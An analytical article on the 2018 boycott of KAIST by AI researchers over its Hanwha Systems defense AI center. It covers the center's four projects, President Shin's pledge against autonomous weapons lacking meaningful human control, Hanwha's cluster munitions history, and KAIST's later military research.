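# The KAIST–Hanwha Systems defense AI center and the 2018 researcher boycott

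## The center and its founders, up to February 2018

In February 2018, the South Korean university KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a joint research center for military uses of artificial intelligence. In April, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, led more than 50 AI researchers in a boycott of the whole university because they feared the center would build weapons able to kill without human control. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised within a day that the university would not develop such weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

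KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run science and engineering university in Daejeon. Hanwha Systems makes radars, command systems and other defense electronics. It belongs to the Hanwha Group, then South Korea's eighth-largest conglomerate. The two called their venture the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence.

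### Autonomous weapons and the letters against them

The term "lethal autonomous weapon" usually refers to a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human decision after someone activates it. The term has no agreed legal definition, according to *What are LAWS?* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. UNODA counts land mines among weapons with autonomous functions, along with missile defenses, sentry systems and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until a target appears and then crash into it.

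The closest thing to a definition of an autonomous weapon is the "working characterization" that a group of government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. The group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had declined to adopt wording based on a system's purpose. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under that wording, software alone is not an autonomous weapon, though it may well be the component that turns an ordinary weapon into one. Much of the argument about KAIST concerns this distinction between a weapon and its components.

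"Meaningful human control" is the standard that opponents of such weapons usually propose, and the one Shin would adopt in his promise. It means that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister that people should keep control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and over individual attacks. South Korea's diplomats had used the phrase in Geneva in 2015, when they said their government was wary of weapons that remove meaningful human control and mentioned malfunctions, gaps in accountability and ethical concerns.

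There is still no agreement on how much human control is enough. A soldier may have to approve every shot, or may only supervise a machine that picks its own targets and intervene to stop it. A commander may also set the limits of a mission beforehand and then let the machine operate alone. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the means of ensuring human control among the main disagreements between states. Turkey's delegate told the Geneva group in September 2026 that control need not be constant or direct.

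AI researchers had taken a public position on autonomous weapons well before KAIST's center existed. On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, Walsh and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, announced an open letter on the subject. The early signatories included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The total later reached 34,378, according to Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which includes the full text.

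The signatories worried mainly about proliferation. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or rare materials. If one major military power pushed ahead, they argued, others would follow, prices would fall, and the weapons would reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. They conceded that replacing soldiers with machines could save lives on the side that owned the machines, but said it might also make it easier to go to war. The signatories also had a professional interest, since most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and did not want those who did to bring a public backlash on the whole field.

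The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" means the ban would still allow defensive systems, and the signatories expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

Walsh collected the signatures for a second letter, this time from founders and directors of robotics and AI companies, which was released in Melbourne in August 2017. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* lists 116 signatories in 26 countries at the release and 126 in 28 countries a few days later. South Korea was not among the 28. They addressed the letter to the CCW's member states, whose first expert meeting had just been cancelled because some governments had not paid their contributions.

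This second letter, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not contain the word "ban", although UNSW's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), presented it as a call for one. The founders implored states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" without specifying how. Both letters were appeals about policy and made no demand of any particular laboratory, unlike the approach Walsh and his colleagues would later take with KAIST.

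### Founding and staffing

The center has two possible founding dates. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, a chronology of the university's security research institute, records, under 18 October 2017, a cooperation agreement with Hanwha Systems and the installation of a "Hanwha Systems-KAIST AI Defense Research Center". The opening ceremony took place on 20 February 2018, under the longer name. The two names almost certainly refer to the same center, which the partners set up on paper in October and presented to the public in February.

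The chronology's entry for 20 February 2018 is for a different center, which KAIST founded with the missile maker LIG Nex1. A third, with the ammunition company Poongsan, dates from 23 November 2017. KAIST had created the security institute itself only in September 2017, as a temporary organization. The Hanwha center was therefore one of three that KAIST founded with arms companies in about four months, as part of a broader move into defense research.

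*Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun's February 2018 report in the Korea Times, gives the best account of the staffing. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part, and Hanwha would send its own people depending on the subject of research. A Hanwha official told the newspaper that the goal was to complete all four of the center's projects by the end of the year. This was a tight schedule for a group of that size, and it makes more sense for algorithms and prototypes than for equipment ready for the armed forces.

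### The four projects

KAIST's announcement named four research areas, which New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* quoted in full. None of the four is a weapon, but all could contribute to one, some much more directly than others.

Command and decision systems collect reports from radars, cameras and units in the field, combine them into a single picture and carry orders back out. AI can sort the reports, rank threats or propose a response. Such a system need not fire weapons. Majumdar's *South Korea demonstrates MUM-T tactics for mine countermeasures* describes how Hanwha Systems and the South Korean navy used an AI-enabled system to manage unmanned vessels in a mine-clearing demonstration in 2026. If engineers connect similar software to missile batteries, it can propose what to strike and with which weapon. An officer may still have to approve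 the strike, but an officer who has only a few seconds and sees only the software's ranking has little to base a decision on. People disagree about whether human control is "meaningful" in such cases.

The second project was navigation for very large unmanned undersea vehicles. Satellite navigation does not work under water because radio signals hardly penetrate the sea, so a submerged vehicle has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors. The errors in that estimate grow with distance. KAIST spoke of "composite" navigation, which presumably meant combining several kinds of sensor to keep the error small.

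South Korea's state weapons laboratory, the Agency for Defense Development, had been studying large underwater drones since 2011. Its work included sonar for detecting submarines, an unarmed use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Underwater Drone to Be Developed to Capture North Korea SLBM*. Hanwha Systems later became a partner in designing a combat model for the navy, according to the same newspaper's *Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering and Hanwha Begin Designing Combat Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. Navigation software does not choose targets, but an armed drone is harder to keep under human control undersea than in the air, because seawater blocks satellite signals and cuts the vehicle off from its operator.

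Aircraft training systems are the furthest from a weapon. AI can, for instance, adapt a simulator's exercises to a pilot's mistakes or play the opponent. A program that has learned to fly and fight in a simulator might one day do so in an unmanned aircraft, but the public descriptions of the project mention only training.

Object tracking and recognition comes closest to what critics feared. The software finds an object in a camera image, classifies it, for example as a truck or a person, and follows it from one frame to the next. UNODA gives the harmless example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. In a weapon, the same output can keep a gun or a missile pointed at the target. If the weapon also has a rule for when to fire, no human decision is left.

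The Asia Business Daily's *How to Detect North Korean Submarines*, a column from the Agency for Defense Development, acknowledges that accurate identification takes far more technical skill on a battlefield than in ordinary surroundings. This difficulty makes a one-year project less likely to produce a working autonomous weapon, and a hastily built weapon more dangerous.

### The announcement and the Korea Times report

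Most people outside South Korea learned of the center from the press. The Korea Times report mattered most because the boycott letter later drew on it. The table shows the report's wording alongside the surviving quotations from KAIST's announcement.

| Subject | KAIST's announcement | Korea Times, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence" | To develop AI technologies for use in military weapons |
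| Command | "AI-based command and decision systems" | "AI-based command system" |
| Undersea vehicles | "composite navigation algorithms for mega-scale unmanned undersea vehicles" | "AI algorithm for an unmanned sub's navigation" |
| Aircraft | "AI-based smart aircraft training systems" | "AI-based aviation training system" |
| Tracking | "AI-based smart object tracking and recognition technology" | "AI-based object-tracking technique" |
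| Missile that controls its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar | Not in the quoted passages | An example of AI arms in general |
| Armed quadcopters | Not in the quoted passages | An example of AI arms in general |
| Weapons that "search for and eliminate targets without human control" | Not in the quoted passages | A description of AI arms in general |

The two versions describe the four projects in almost the same words. All the alarming material is in the last three rows, where Jun was explaining what AI arms are, not what KAIST planned to build. Some of that language comes from the 2015 open letter, which mentions armed quadcopters that "search for and eliminate people" and calls autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms, a phrase that Jun's report repeats with small changes. Walsh, who had publicized the letter with Russell in 2015,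 encountered some of its language again three years later in a newspaper story about KAIST.

The letter does not mention the missile. The missile Jun describes would not clearly count as an autonomous weapon, because it adjusts its own flight and monitors for radar, but Jun does not say that it chooses a target.

Still, careless reading doesn't fully explain the alarm. Jun's list of autonomous arms also includes unmanned submarines with AI, which sound much like the center's undersea project. Jun also wrote in the opening sentence, which is about the center itself, that Hanwha Systems and KAIST were joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. New Atlas, working from KAIST's announcement, also put "autonomous weapons" in its headline.

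The partners may have used such language themselves. In *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, published in the same newspaper in April 2018, Park wrote that the two had issued a press release announcing their entry into the competition for autonomous arms. Park added that Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, had spoken at the time of combining AI with existing "weapons systems".

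The original could settle the question, but KAIST removed its news item about the opening from its website. The passages that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and New Atlas quoted from the announcement do not mention autonomous weapons. Park's sentence about the competition is a paraphrase that closely resembles the opening of the February report, so it may reflect the newspaper's earlier wording rather than the release. It is also unclear whether KAIST's news item and the press release were the same text. Chang's remark is better evidence, since Park put the words "weapons systems" in quotation marks, but a weapons system can use AI without letting it decide to kill. On this evidence, the center was plainly doing weapons-related research, but the surviving quotations cannot show whether anyone there intended to remove humans from that decision.

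### Hanwha's weapons record

The choice of partner made suspicion more understandable, because a Hanwha company had for years made cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over an area. A 2008 convention bans these weapons for countries that have joined it. South Korea has not joined, citing the security situation on the Korean peninsula.

The clearest evidence that Hanwha made cluster munitions is the company's own admission. In 2007 Norway's state pension fund held about 7.5 million kroner of shares in Hanwha Corporation, the group's parent company. The fund's ethics council noticed a "Scattering Bomb" on the company's website, and Norway's central bank wrote to ask whether it was a cluster weapon. In its reply of 7 May 2007, reproduced in the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation* (2007), the company acknowledged that it had manufactured two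 types of rocket that "can be classified as cluster/cargo munitions" and, in the past, a cluster bomb. It said it had supplied its munitions only to the South Korean government, for self-defense.

The council recommended exclusion a week later. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance announced the decision on 11 January 2008, after the fund had sold its shares, in *One producer of cluster munitions and two producers of nuclear weapons excluded* (2008).

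Hanwha continued to make cluster munitions after that. South Korea's government told the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor that Hanwha had made 42,800 cluster shells for 155 mm artillery and 6,150 rockets for a multiple launcher in 2011, according to the Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. A comparable extended-range shell from Poongsan holds 49 bomblets. If Hanwha's held as many, the shells it made that year contained about 2.1 million. The Monitor also reports an apparent export of Hanwha rockets to Pakistan in 2008, which seems inconsistent with the assurance to Norway the year before.

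Production may have paused by 2016. South Korea's procurement agency stated that domestic companies had made no cluster munitions that year, but it inferred this from having acquired none from them.

All of this concerns Hanwha Corporation, the parent company of Hanwha Systems. When Walsh brought up cluster munitions in April 2018, Park reported, a Hanwha Systems spokesman objected that the parent company made them. The Norwegian documents show that the spokesman was right, since Hanwha Corporation answered the letter and was the company the fund excluded. How much the distinction should count is a matter of judgment. KAIST's partner was a defense electronics firm with no known part in making the munitions, but its parent had continued to make them after more than a hundred other states had agreed to a ban. Hanwha sold the cluster munitions business only later.

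Some of KAIST's other new partners had similar records. Norway had excluded Poongsan for the same reason in 2006, and in 2017 LIG Nex1 was advertising a missile with a submunition warhead, though the Monitor could not establish which company made the submunitions.

Another weapon often mentioned in this connection is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea. Samsung Techwin began developing it with Korea University in 2003 and had prototypes by 2006. Hanwha later acquired Samsung Techwin, which is now Hanwha Aerospace. Neither KAIST nor Hanwha Systems developed the gun.

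The SGR-A1 combines infrared and ordinary cameras with a laser rangefinder, and can carry a light machine gun. It treats anyone who enters the demilitarized zone as an enemy and asks for an access code by voice. If the person does not give the correct code, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons.

Sources disagree on whether the robot can fire without a soldier's approval. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described two modes, one in which a soldier fires the gun and another in which the robot fires it by itself. In 2010 Samsung Techwin's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, denied this, saying that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected. In 2018 New Atlas also cited reports that the border robots could not fire without human approval.

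The two accounts may be compatible if the design allowed an automatic mode that the army's version lacked or that soldiers never switched on. This is hard to check because much about the project is secret, including the number of guns in service. Whether the gun counts as autonomous also depends on whether it is judged by how it is used or by what it can do. A gun that fires only on a soldier's command is under human control in use, but if it has a working automatic mode, it could still count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the capability standard that the Geneva group settled on in 2026, even if nobody had ever used that mode.

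## The boycott and the assurance, March and April 2018

### Questions to KAIST in March

On 5 March 2018, two weeks after the opening ceremony, Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, with copies to Shin and to the country's ambassador in Geneva. She quoted KAIST's own announcement on two of the four projects, the command system and the object tracking, and asked about "the weaponization of these systems". She attributed the separate claim that the center would build fully autonomous weapons to "reports". She wanted the government to respond at the CCW session in April and suggested that it outlaw the development of such weapons. She also mentioned that a KAIST representative had given a presentation at the 2016 session, so the university was already familiar with the debate.

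Walsh also wrote to Shin in early March, as an individual, not on behalf of his university. Russell, who later described these events to Hsu in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, knew of no reply to Walsh or to the Campaign. Shin had received only a copy of Wareham's letter and may have left the ministry to answer it, but Walsh had put his questions directly to the university. Russell also wrote to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST. Kang apparently knew nothing about the Hanwha contract, which KAIST had made after he left office.

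After two weeks without an answer, Walsh proposed a boycott and began asking colleagues to sign, probably around 20 March. That month, KAIST signed a memorandum with the South Korean army on advanced combat systems, as Park reported.

### The boycott letter

Walsh released the letter on Wednesday 4 April, five days before the next round of talks in Geneva. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) quotes him as hoping the boycott would "add urgency" to those talks.

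The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) declared that its signatories would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave assurances that the center would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". For example, they would not visit the campus, host visitors from the university or take part in its research projects.

The penalty therefore applied to every department of the university, although the demand concerned only one center. The demand was also easy to meet, because the signatories asked only for a statement from the president. They did not ask KAIST to close the center, end the partnership with Hanwha Systems or let outsiders see the research.

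Their case against autonomous weapons closely followed the company founders' letter of August 2017. They argued that such weapons would be the third revolution in warfare, allowing people to fight wars faster and on a larger scale. Despots and terrorists could turn them on innocent populations, and once the weapons existed, it would be hard to go back.

The signatories also cited blinding lasers as a precedent, writing of autonomous weapons that "we can simply decide not to develop them". States banned blinding lasers in 1995, through a protocol to the CCW, before armies used them regularly. The example shows that states can give up a weapon before it spreads, but a blinding laser is easier to define than an autonomous weapon. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. An autonomous weapon has no equally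 distinctive part, because most of its software could also run in a system that a soldier controls.

The signatories relied on the Korea Times for their knowledge of the center. They introduced the letter's key quotation with "It has been reported" and took it from the newspaper's opening sentence, about the global competition to develop autonomous arms. They named none of the four projects, one of which was a training system for aircraft, although Wareham had quoted two of them a month earlier.

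Reports soon presented the newspaper's general examples of AI arms as descriptions of the center. Meyer (2018) wrote in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* that the project aimed to create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Of these, only the submarines resemble anything KAIST had announced. Walsh said he "had been advised" of four autonomous weapons projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018). The center had four projects, so whoever advised him had probably counted all of them as weapons, including the training system.

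The published list has 57 names from 30 countries and territories. They include Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, two pioneers of deep learning, the main technique in modern object recognition. The list also includes Russell, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab, Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge and Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University. Most countries had one or two signatories, none had more than four, and no signatory worked in South Korea.

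### Shin's answer

KAIST responded within hours, according to Global News' *Scientists threaten to boycott South Korean university over AI weapons*. Times Higher Education carried Shin's statement on 4 April, while The Korea Herald's *Korea's KAIST rebuts global boycott* dates it to Thursday 5 April. Both dates can be right because Korea is eight hours ahead of Britain in April.

A journalist may have prompted the statement. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST issued its denial after the magazine contacted it. Either way, publicity led KAIST to respond with the statement in about a day, after a month of private letters had failed to produce one. The Korea Herald reported that KAIST also emailed the signatories, and that some replied to thank it for the clarification.

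Some parts of Shin's statement are stronger than others. He first said that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". This covers the whole university, but it describes only an intention, which can change. Shin defined neither term, and "killer robots" is a campaign slogan with no technical meaning.

He then said that the center itself did not intend to develop such weapons and that its research activities "do not target individual attacks". The second phrase is unclear. Wareham had asked in a March letter how South Korea would keep human control over "individual attacks", and Shin had a copy, so KAIST may have taken the words from it. If so, he presumably meant that the center was not working on software to carry out particular attacks.

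In his firmest commitment about future work, Shin said that KAIST would not conduct "research activities counter to human dignity", including "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". He used the signatories' own wording but gave them more than they had asked for, because he spoke for all of KAIST and ruled out research as well as development. Their wording also made his pledge vague, because it still allowed KAIST to work on autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, and nobody had specified how much control that required.

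Shin described the center's work as algorithms for efficient logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and said KAIST would educate researchers and provide consultation. Logistics had not been in the February announcement, and Shin's list left out the command system and object tracking, the two announced projects closest to the choice of targets. KAIST had apparently not dropped them, since Park still listed all four projects on 5 April and Global News attributed the same four to the university. The teaching and consulting role also fits poorly with the 25 KAIST researchers the Korea Times had reported in February. Park also noted that KAIST's press release introduced Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm". A short statement has to leave things out, but these choices all made the center look less military than it was.

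### What the promise restricts

Object tracking is a good test of the promise because it is useful in ordinary cameras and in weapons. A hypothetical example is an armed unmanned vehicle that has a camera and runs KAIST's software.

| Step | What the system does | Effect of Shin's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Finds something in the image that may be an object | None |
| Tracking | Follows the object from frame to frame and predicts its next position | None, even if the output keeps a gun pointed at the object |
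| Identifying | Labels the object, for example as a truck, a soldier or a civilian | Unclear |
| Deciding | Settles whether to attack | Rules out a decision without meaningful human control |
| Firing | Releases the weapon | Rules out firing that does not follow from a humanly controlled decision |

Identification is the disputed step. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had listed it among the "critical functions" that people should control. On that view, software that labels people as soldiers without a human check has already taken over part of the decision. Shin did not adopt the list. How well an operator can check the label depends on what they see. The camera image might show that the "soldier" is a farmer with a rake, but an operator who sees only a symbol on a map has to trust the label.

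Shin's promise has its clearest effect at the fourth step. Under it, KAIST could not write a rule that made the vehicle fire whenever the software recognized a soldier. KAIST could still write everything such a rule depends on, and someone else could then add the rule. The promise does not bind Hanwha Systems, and its text leaves unclear whether KAIST would have broken it if Hanwha built an autonomous weapon around KAIST's tracking software.

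Walsh read the promise more generously. In Defence Connect's *AI and robotics researchers drop university boycott*, he welcomed KAIST's agreement to ensure "meaningful human control of any AI-based weapon that will be developed". Shin had promised only to refrain from certain research, not to control what others built with the rest of KAIST's research.

Walsh had a similar worry about the undersea vehicle, telling Reuters that it remained unclear how anyone could establish meaningful human control of an unmanned submarine that was submerged and unable to communicate. Shin's statement does not explain how. An engineer might require the vehicle to surface and get human approval before an attack, which would keep a person in the decision. Commanders might instead restrict its targets before it dives, but many critics consider that too little control.

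KAIST said on 5 April that it would still cooperate with Hanwha Systems and research defense technologies, Park reported. Shin did not offer inspections or regular reports, and the signatories had not demanded them. Russell told Hsu that the statement was the best they could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself". He added that many signatories thought they would have to monitor KAIST's work to see whether the declaration had meaning. They had not agreed on a way to do this, and companies and armies seldom publish the details of weapons research.

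### The end of the boycott

Walsh did not accept the statement at once. He said it made "two significant concessions", on autonomous weapons and on human control, but told Times Higher Education that it left "some questions unanswered" and that he had to consult the other signatories. He told CNN, in remarks Meyer quoted, that he still had "a few question marks" but that KAIST had broadly responded appropriately.

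On Monday 9 April he announced that the researchers were ending the boycott, TRT World reported in *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. KAIST announced the withdrawal the same day, according to Sohn's *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*.

An item by Crowder (2018) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists appears to contradict this date, because it is dated 6 April but describes the boycott as already over. Crowder also placed the letter "last week" and the Geneva talks "this week", which makes sense only in the week of 9 April. The printed date is therefore probably wrong, or belongs to an earlier version of the item.

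*Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university* (Cuthbertson, 2018) reports 57 signatories on 5 April, which matches the published list, but the closing press release gives 56. The release may have left out Walsh because he was the organizer, or one person may have dropped out.

The release, which Conn reproduced, has more serious problems in its description of the center and its partner. According to the release, people had reported at the opening that KAIST was developing weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control". As Hsu correctly noted, the newspaper used those words to define autonomous arms, not to describe the center. The boycott letter does not contain this mistake.

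The release also names Hanwha Systems as a maker of cluster munitions "despite an UN ban". Its parent company made them, and the ban does not bind South Korea. The background notes to the boycott letter, by contrast, attributed the munitions to "Hanwha", in a paragraph about the group, and stated that South Korea was outside the convention. A Hanwha Systems spokesman had publicly corrected the claim about his company four days before the release repeated it.

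Finally, the release attributes the SGR-A1 sentry gun to Hanwha Systems and calls it "fully autonomous". Samsung Techwin developed the gun, and sources disagree on whether it can fire by itself. The release is right that Norway excluded Hanwha in 2008, although that, too, concerned the parent company. The release quotes Shin's promise accurately, but its errors made the evidence against the center and its partner look stronger than it was.

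### Was the boycott justified?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory's research, Crowder reported. His objection has some merit, because many of the people who stood to lose visits and joint projects probably had nothing to do with the center. It was to involve 25 KAIST researchers, and KAIST had 60 professors working in AI, according to the notes to the boycott letter. The boycott would also have affected chemists and mathematicians.

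But a boycott of the center alone would have had almost no effect on KAIST, since few foreign academics were likely to work in a South Korean defense laboratory anyway. Only the president could speak for the university, and the signatories gave him a reason to do so. Crowder granted that Arkin might have a point, but he expected little from the UN talks and thought "perhaps only extreme actions" could slow the development of such weapons.

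Russell told Hsu that he normally had "misgivings" about boycotts but found this one appropriate because AI researchers had already publicly shown broad opposition to lethal autonomous weapons. He compared their responsibility to that of doctors, whose profession forbids them to take part in executions.

Later evidence supports him on the agreement. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. If their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The last two answers concern the respondents' own employers, though, and someone who would resign might still object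 to boycotting a foreign university. The survey's three categories also leave out most of what the center planned, such as command systems and object tracking. They cover only one item in Shin's description, logistics, which researchers on average weakly supported.

Bengio was less hesitant about boycotts. He told Hsu that one was worth trying "even if it does not work all the time", and that its most important side effect was educating people, governments and organizations about the moral side of AI. He argued that machines don't understand moral values, so a human should be significantly involved wherever someone's life, well-being or dignity is at stake. The boycott could educate the public even if KAIST had never planned an autonomous weapon, but only if the public got an accurate account of the center, and the closing release gave a poor one.

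KAIST maintained that the researchers had misread its plans. Shin was "saddened" by a boycott over something the university was only "allegedly" doing, and he said he was reaffirming its position, not changing it. *Activism by the AI Community*, a 2020 study, comes close to this version, describing KAIST as having "clarified" that it would not work on such weapons. Walsh, by contrast, spoke of concessions and told New Atlas that the boycott was "an overnight success". The surviving documents can't show what KAIST would have done without the boycott. But if it was all a misunderstanding, a short reply to Walsh in March could have cleared it up.

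Walsh accepted some military uses of AI. He said nobody should risk life or limb to clear a minefield, because this was "a perfect job for a robot". But he opposed letting a machine decide who lives or dies. He doubted that engineers could solve the problem by programming weapons to behave ethically, because any program can be hacked and "bad actors", in which he included North Korea, would remove the safeguards.

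He was less consistent about which laboratories he objected to. In Defence Connect's *Leading AI and robotics researchers to boycott university developing killer drones*, he warned that any other university planning a lab "in this space" should think again, which could discourage the mine-clearing research he approved of. He told The Engineer that he and his colleagues could not "sit back and watch" a top university work with such a controversial partner. Yet neither the letter nor the closing release mentions the centers that KAIST had founded with LIG Nex1 and Poongsan, although Norway had excluded Poongsan over cluster munitions two years before Hanwha. Shin had made his promise for the whole university, so it also covered those centers, which the signatories' demand did not.

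## KAIST and Hanwha after the promise, 2018 to 2026

### The ethics subcommittee and the June workshop

By June 2018, two months after the boycott, KAIST had created an ethics subcommittee under the KAIST Institute for Artificial Intelligence to study the ethical questions that AI raises, according to Jun in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*. Jun did not mention any power to review defense contracts. The subcommittee probably had none, because KAIST listed the Hanwha center under its security institute, and a subcommittee of a separate research institute would have had no obvious say in that institute's contracts.

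It is unclear how much the boycott had to do with the subcommittee. Jun discussed them together, but a KAIST group working on software that infers human emotions had been studying AI ethics since December 2016.

That group and the AI institute invited Walsh to a public forum on 21 June, ten weeks after he had called off the boycott. His announced topics were the ethical arguments for and against autonomous weapons and the UN talks about banning them. UnBias, a British research project on algorithmic bias, lists the other speakers as Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, on Japanese AI researchers; Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham, on ethics work at the engineers' association IEEE; and Lee Soo-young of KAIST, on what kind of ethics people should teach future AI. Korean journalists came to follow up on the boycott. KAIST gave its best-known critic a platform in front of the press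 when it was no longer under pressure to do so, but none of the announced talks was about the center's own research.

### What became of the center

Hanwha Systems had wanted to finish the center's four projects by the end of 2018. No results from any of them are publicly known in Korean or English. There is also no known report that the center closed or changed its name, or that anyone outside KAIST checked whether it kept its promise.

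KAIST's chronology of its security institute runs to November 2021 and mentions the center only at its founding. It does follow some of the institute's other ventures, recording that KAIST and Poongsan began a third phase of their cooperation in January 2021 and that an army research institute changed its name that November. The lack of later entries is only weak evidence that the Hanwha center lapsed without a renewal, because the chronology also omits Hanwha's promise in May 2021 of 10 billion won for a space research center, which KAIST placed under one of its vice presidents. The defense center may have ended quietly, become part of a later project or continued without publicity.

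The partnership continued. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's Graduate School of AI, Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. The two would choose research projects together and test HAiQV, Hanwha's AI platform. The company would also favor the school's students for internships and jobs. Lee did not mention the 2018 center, so it is unclear whether the new agreement replaced it.

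### KAIST's other defense research

KAIST expanded its defense work after the promise. It signed an agreement with the navy six weeks after the boycott ended, opened an Army AI Cooperation Center in March 2019, and agreed that September to share supercomputers with the army's analysts. In April 2020 it made the security institute permanent. The table lists the main projects and agreements.

| Date | Work | Partner or sponsor | Stated purpose |
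|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Smart Defense 4.0 Research Center | LIG Nex1 | None beyond the name |
| March 2018 | Cooperation agreement | Army | Advanced combat systems |
| May 2018 | Cooperation agreement | Navy | None given |
| 2019 | Future Defense AI Research Center | Not named | Core technologies for defense AI, attracting researchers |
| August 2020 | Agreement with the Graduate School of AI | Hanwha Systems | Joint research, tests of HAiQV, recruitment |
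| December 2020 | Theatre Defense Research Center | Defense ministry | Guidance and control, upper-atmosphere defense |
| May 2023 | Army research center, moved to KAIST | Army | Research in five divisions, including AI and unmanned systems |
| July 2023 | Autonomy Hub | Hanwha Aerospace | Off-road driving for military unmanned vehicles |
| July 2025 | Agreement with more than ten partners | Hanwha Systems | Defense AI that South Korea can run independently |
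| Planned, October 2026 | Defense AI hub in Daejeon | Defense ministry | Agentic AI |

None of the public descriptions of this work mentions a weapon that chooses its own targets, but several are too short to rule one out, especially those of the LIG Nex1 center and the two agreements of 2018. KAIST said in April 2018 that it would keep researching defense technologies, so military funding alone does not show that it broke its promise.

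KAIST announced that the 2019 center would run for seven years under Yong Man Ro, an electrical engineer. The same announcement covered a six-year, 3.6 billion won laboratory for swarms of unmanned machines under another professor, Hyun Myung. Swarm software has to divide tasks among many machines, and in an armed swarm one of those tasks could be attacking. KAIST did not say whether the laboratory would study this. Ro also became head of a Center for Applied Research in AI, and Shin attended its opening in December 2019, according to KAIST's *Open ceremony for Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Shin, the president who had made the promise, was therefore still in office and involved as this work grew.

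The Theatre Defense Research Center seems to be the closest of these projects to a weapon. KAIST's *Research Center* lists its goals as guidance and control and the defense of the upper atmosphere, which presumably means intercepting missiles. Guidance software calculates the path an interceptor has to fly to hit its target, and control software keeps the interceptor on that path. Both start working after someone or something has chosen the target, so Shin's promise doesn't clearly cover them, although an interceptor is a weapon.

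The army's Research Center for Future & Innovation is a different case because the army runs it. *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (Lee, 2023) reports that the center grew from two divisions to five when it moved to KAIST, and that an army official called it the first military organization inside a civilian educational or research institution. Shin spoke only for KAIST, so on a plain reading his promise does not cover soldiers who do their own research on the campus, even if they work next door to people it does cover.

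Something similar applies to an electronic warfare center that the aircraft maker KAI set up with Hanwha Systems and the AI company Funzin. Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* places it at a KAI facility within KAIST, and the university's leaders attended the opening. Electronic warfare involves detecting and jamming an enemy's radar and radio. The public description of the center mentions no weapon that chooses targets.

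In July 2025 KAIST joined other universities and AI companies in an agreement with Hanwha Systems on "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country or company can run on its own infrastructure and data. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* gives the aim as self-reliance in defense AI but identifies no weapon. KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim's Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* describes a test in which KAIST researchers had a humanoid robot steer a navy vessel, a task that does not involve firing weapons.

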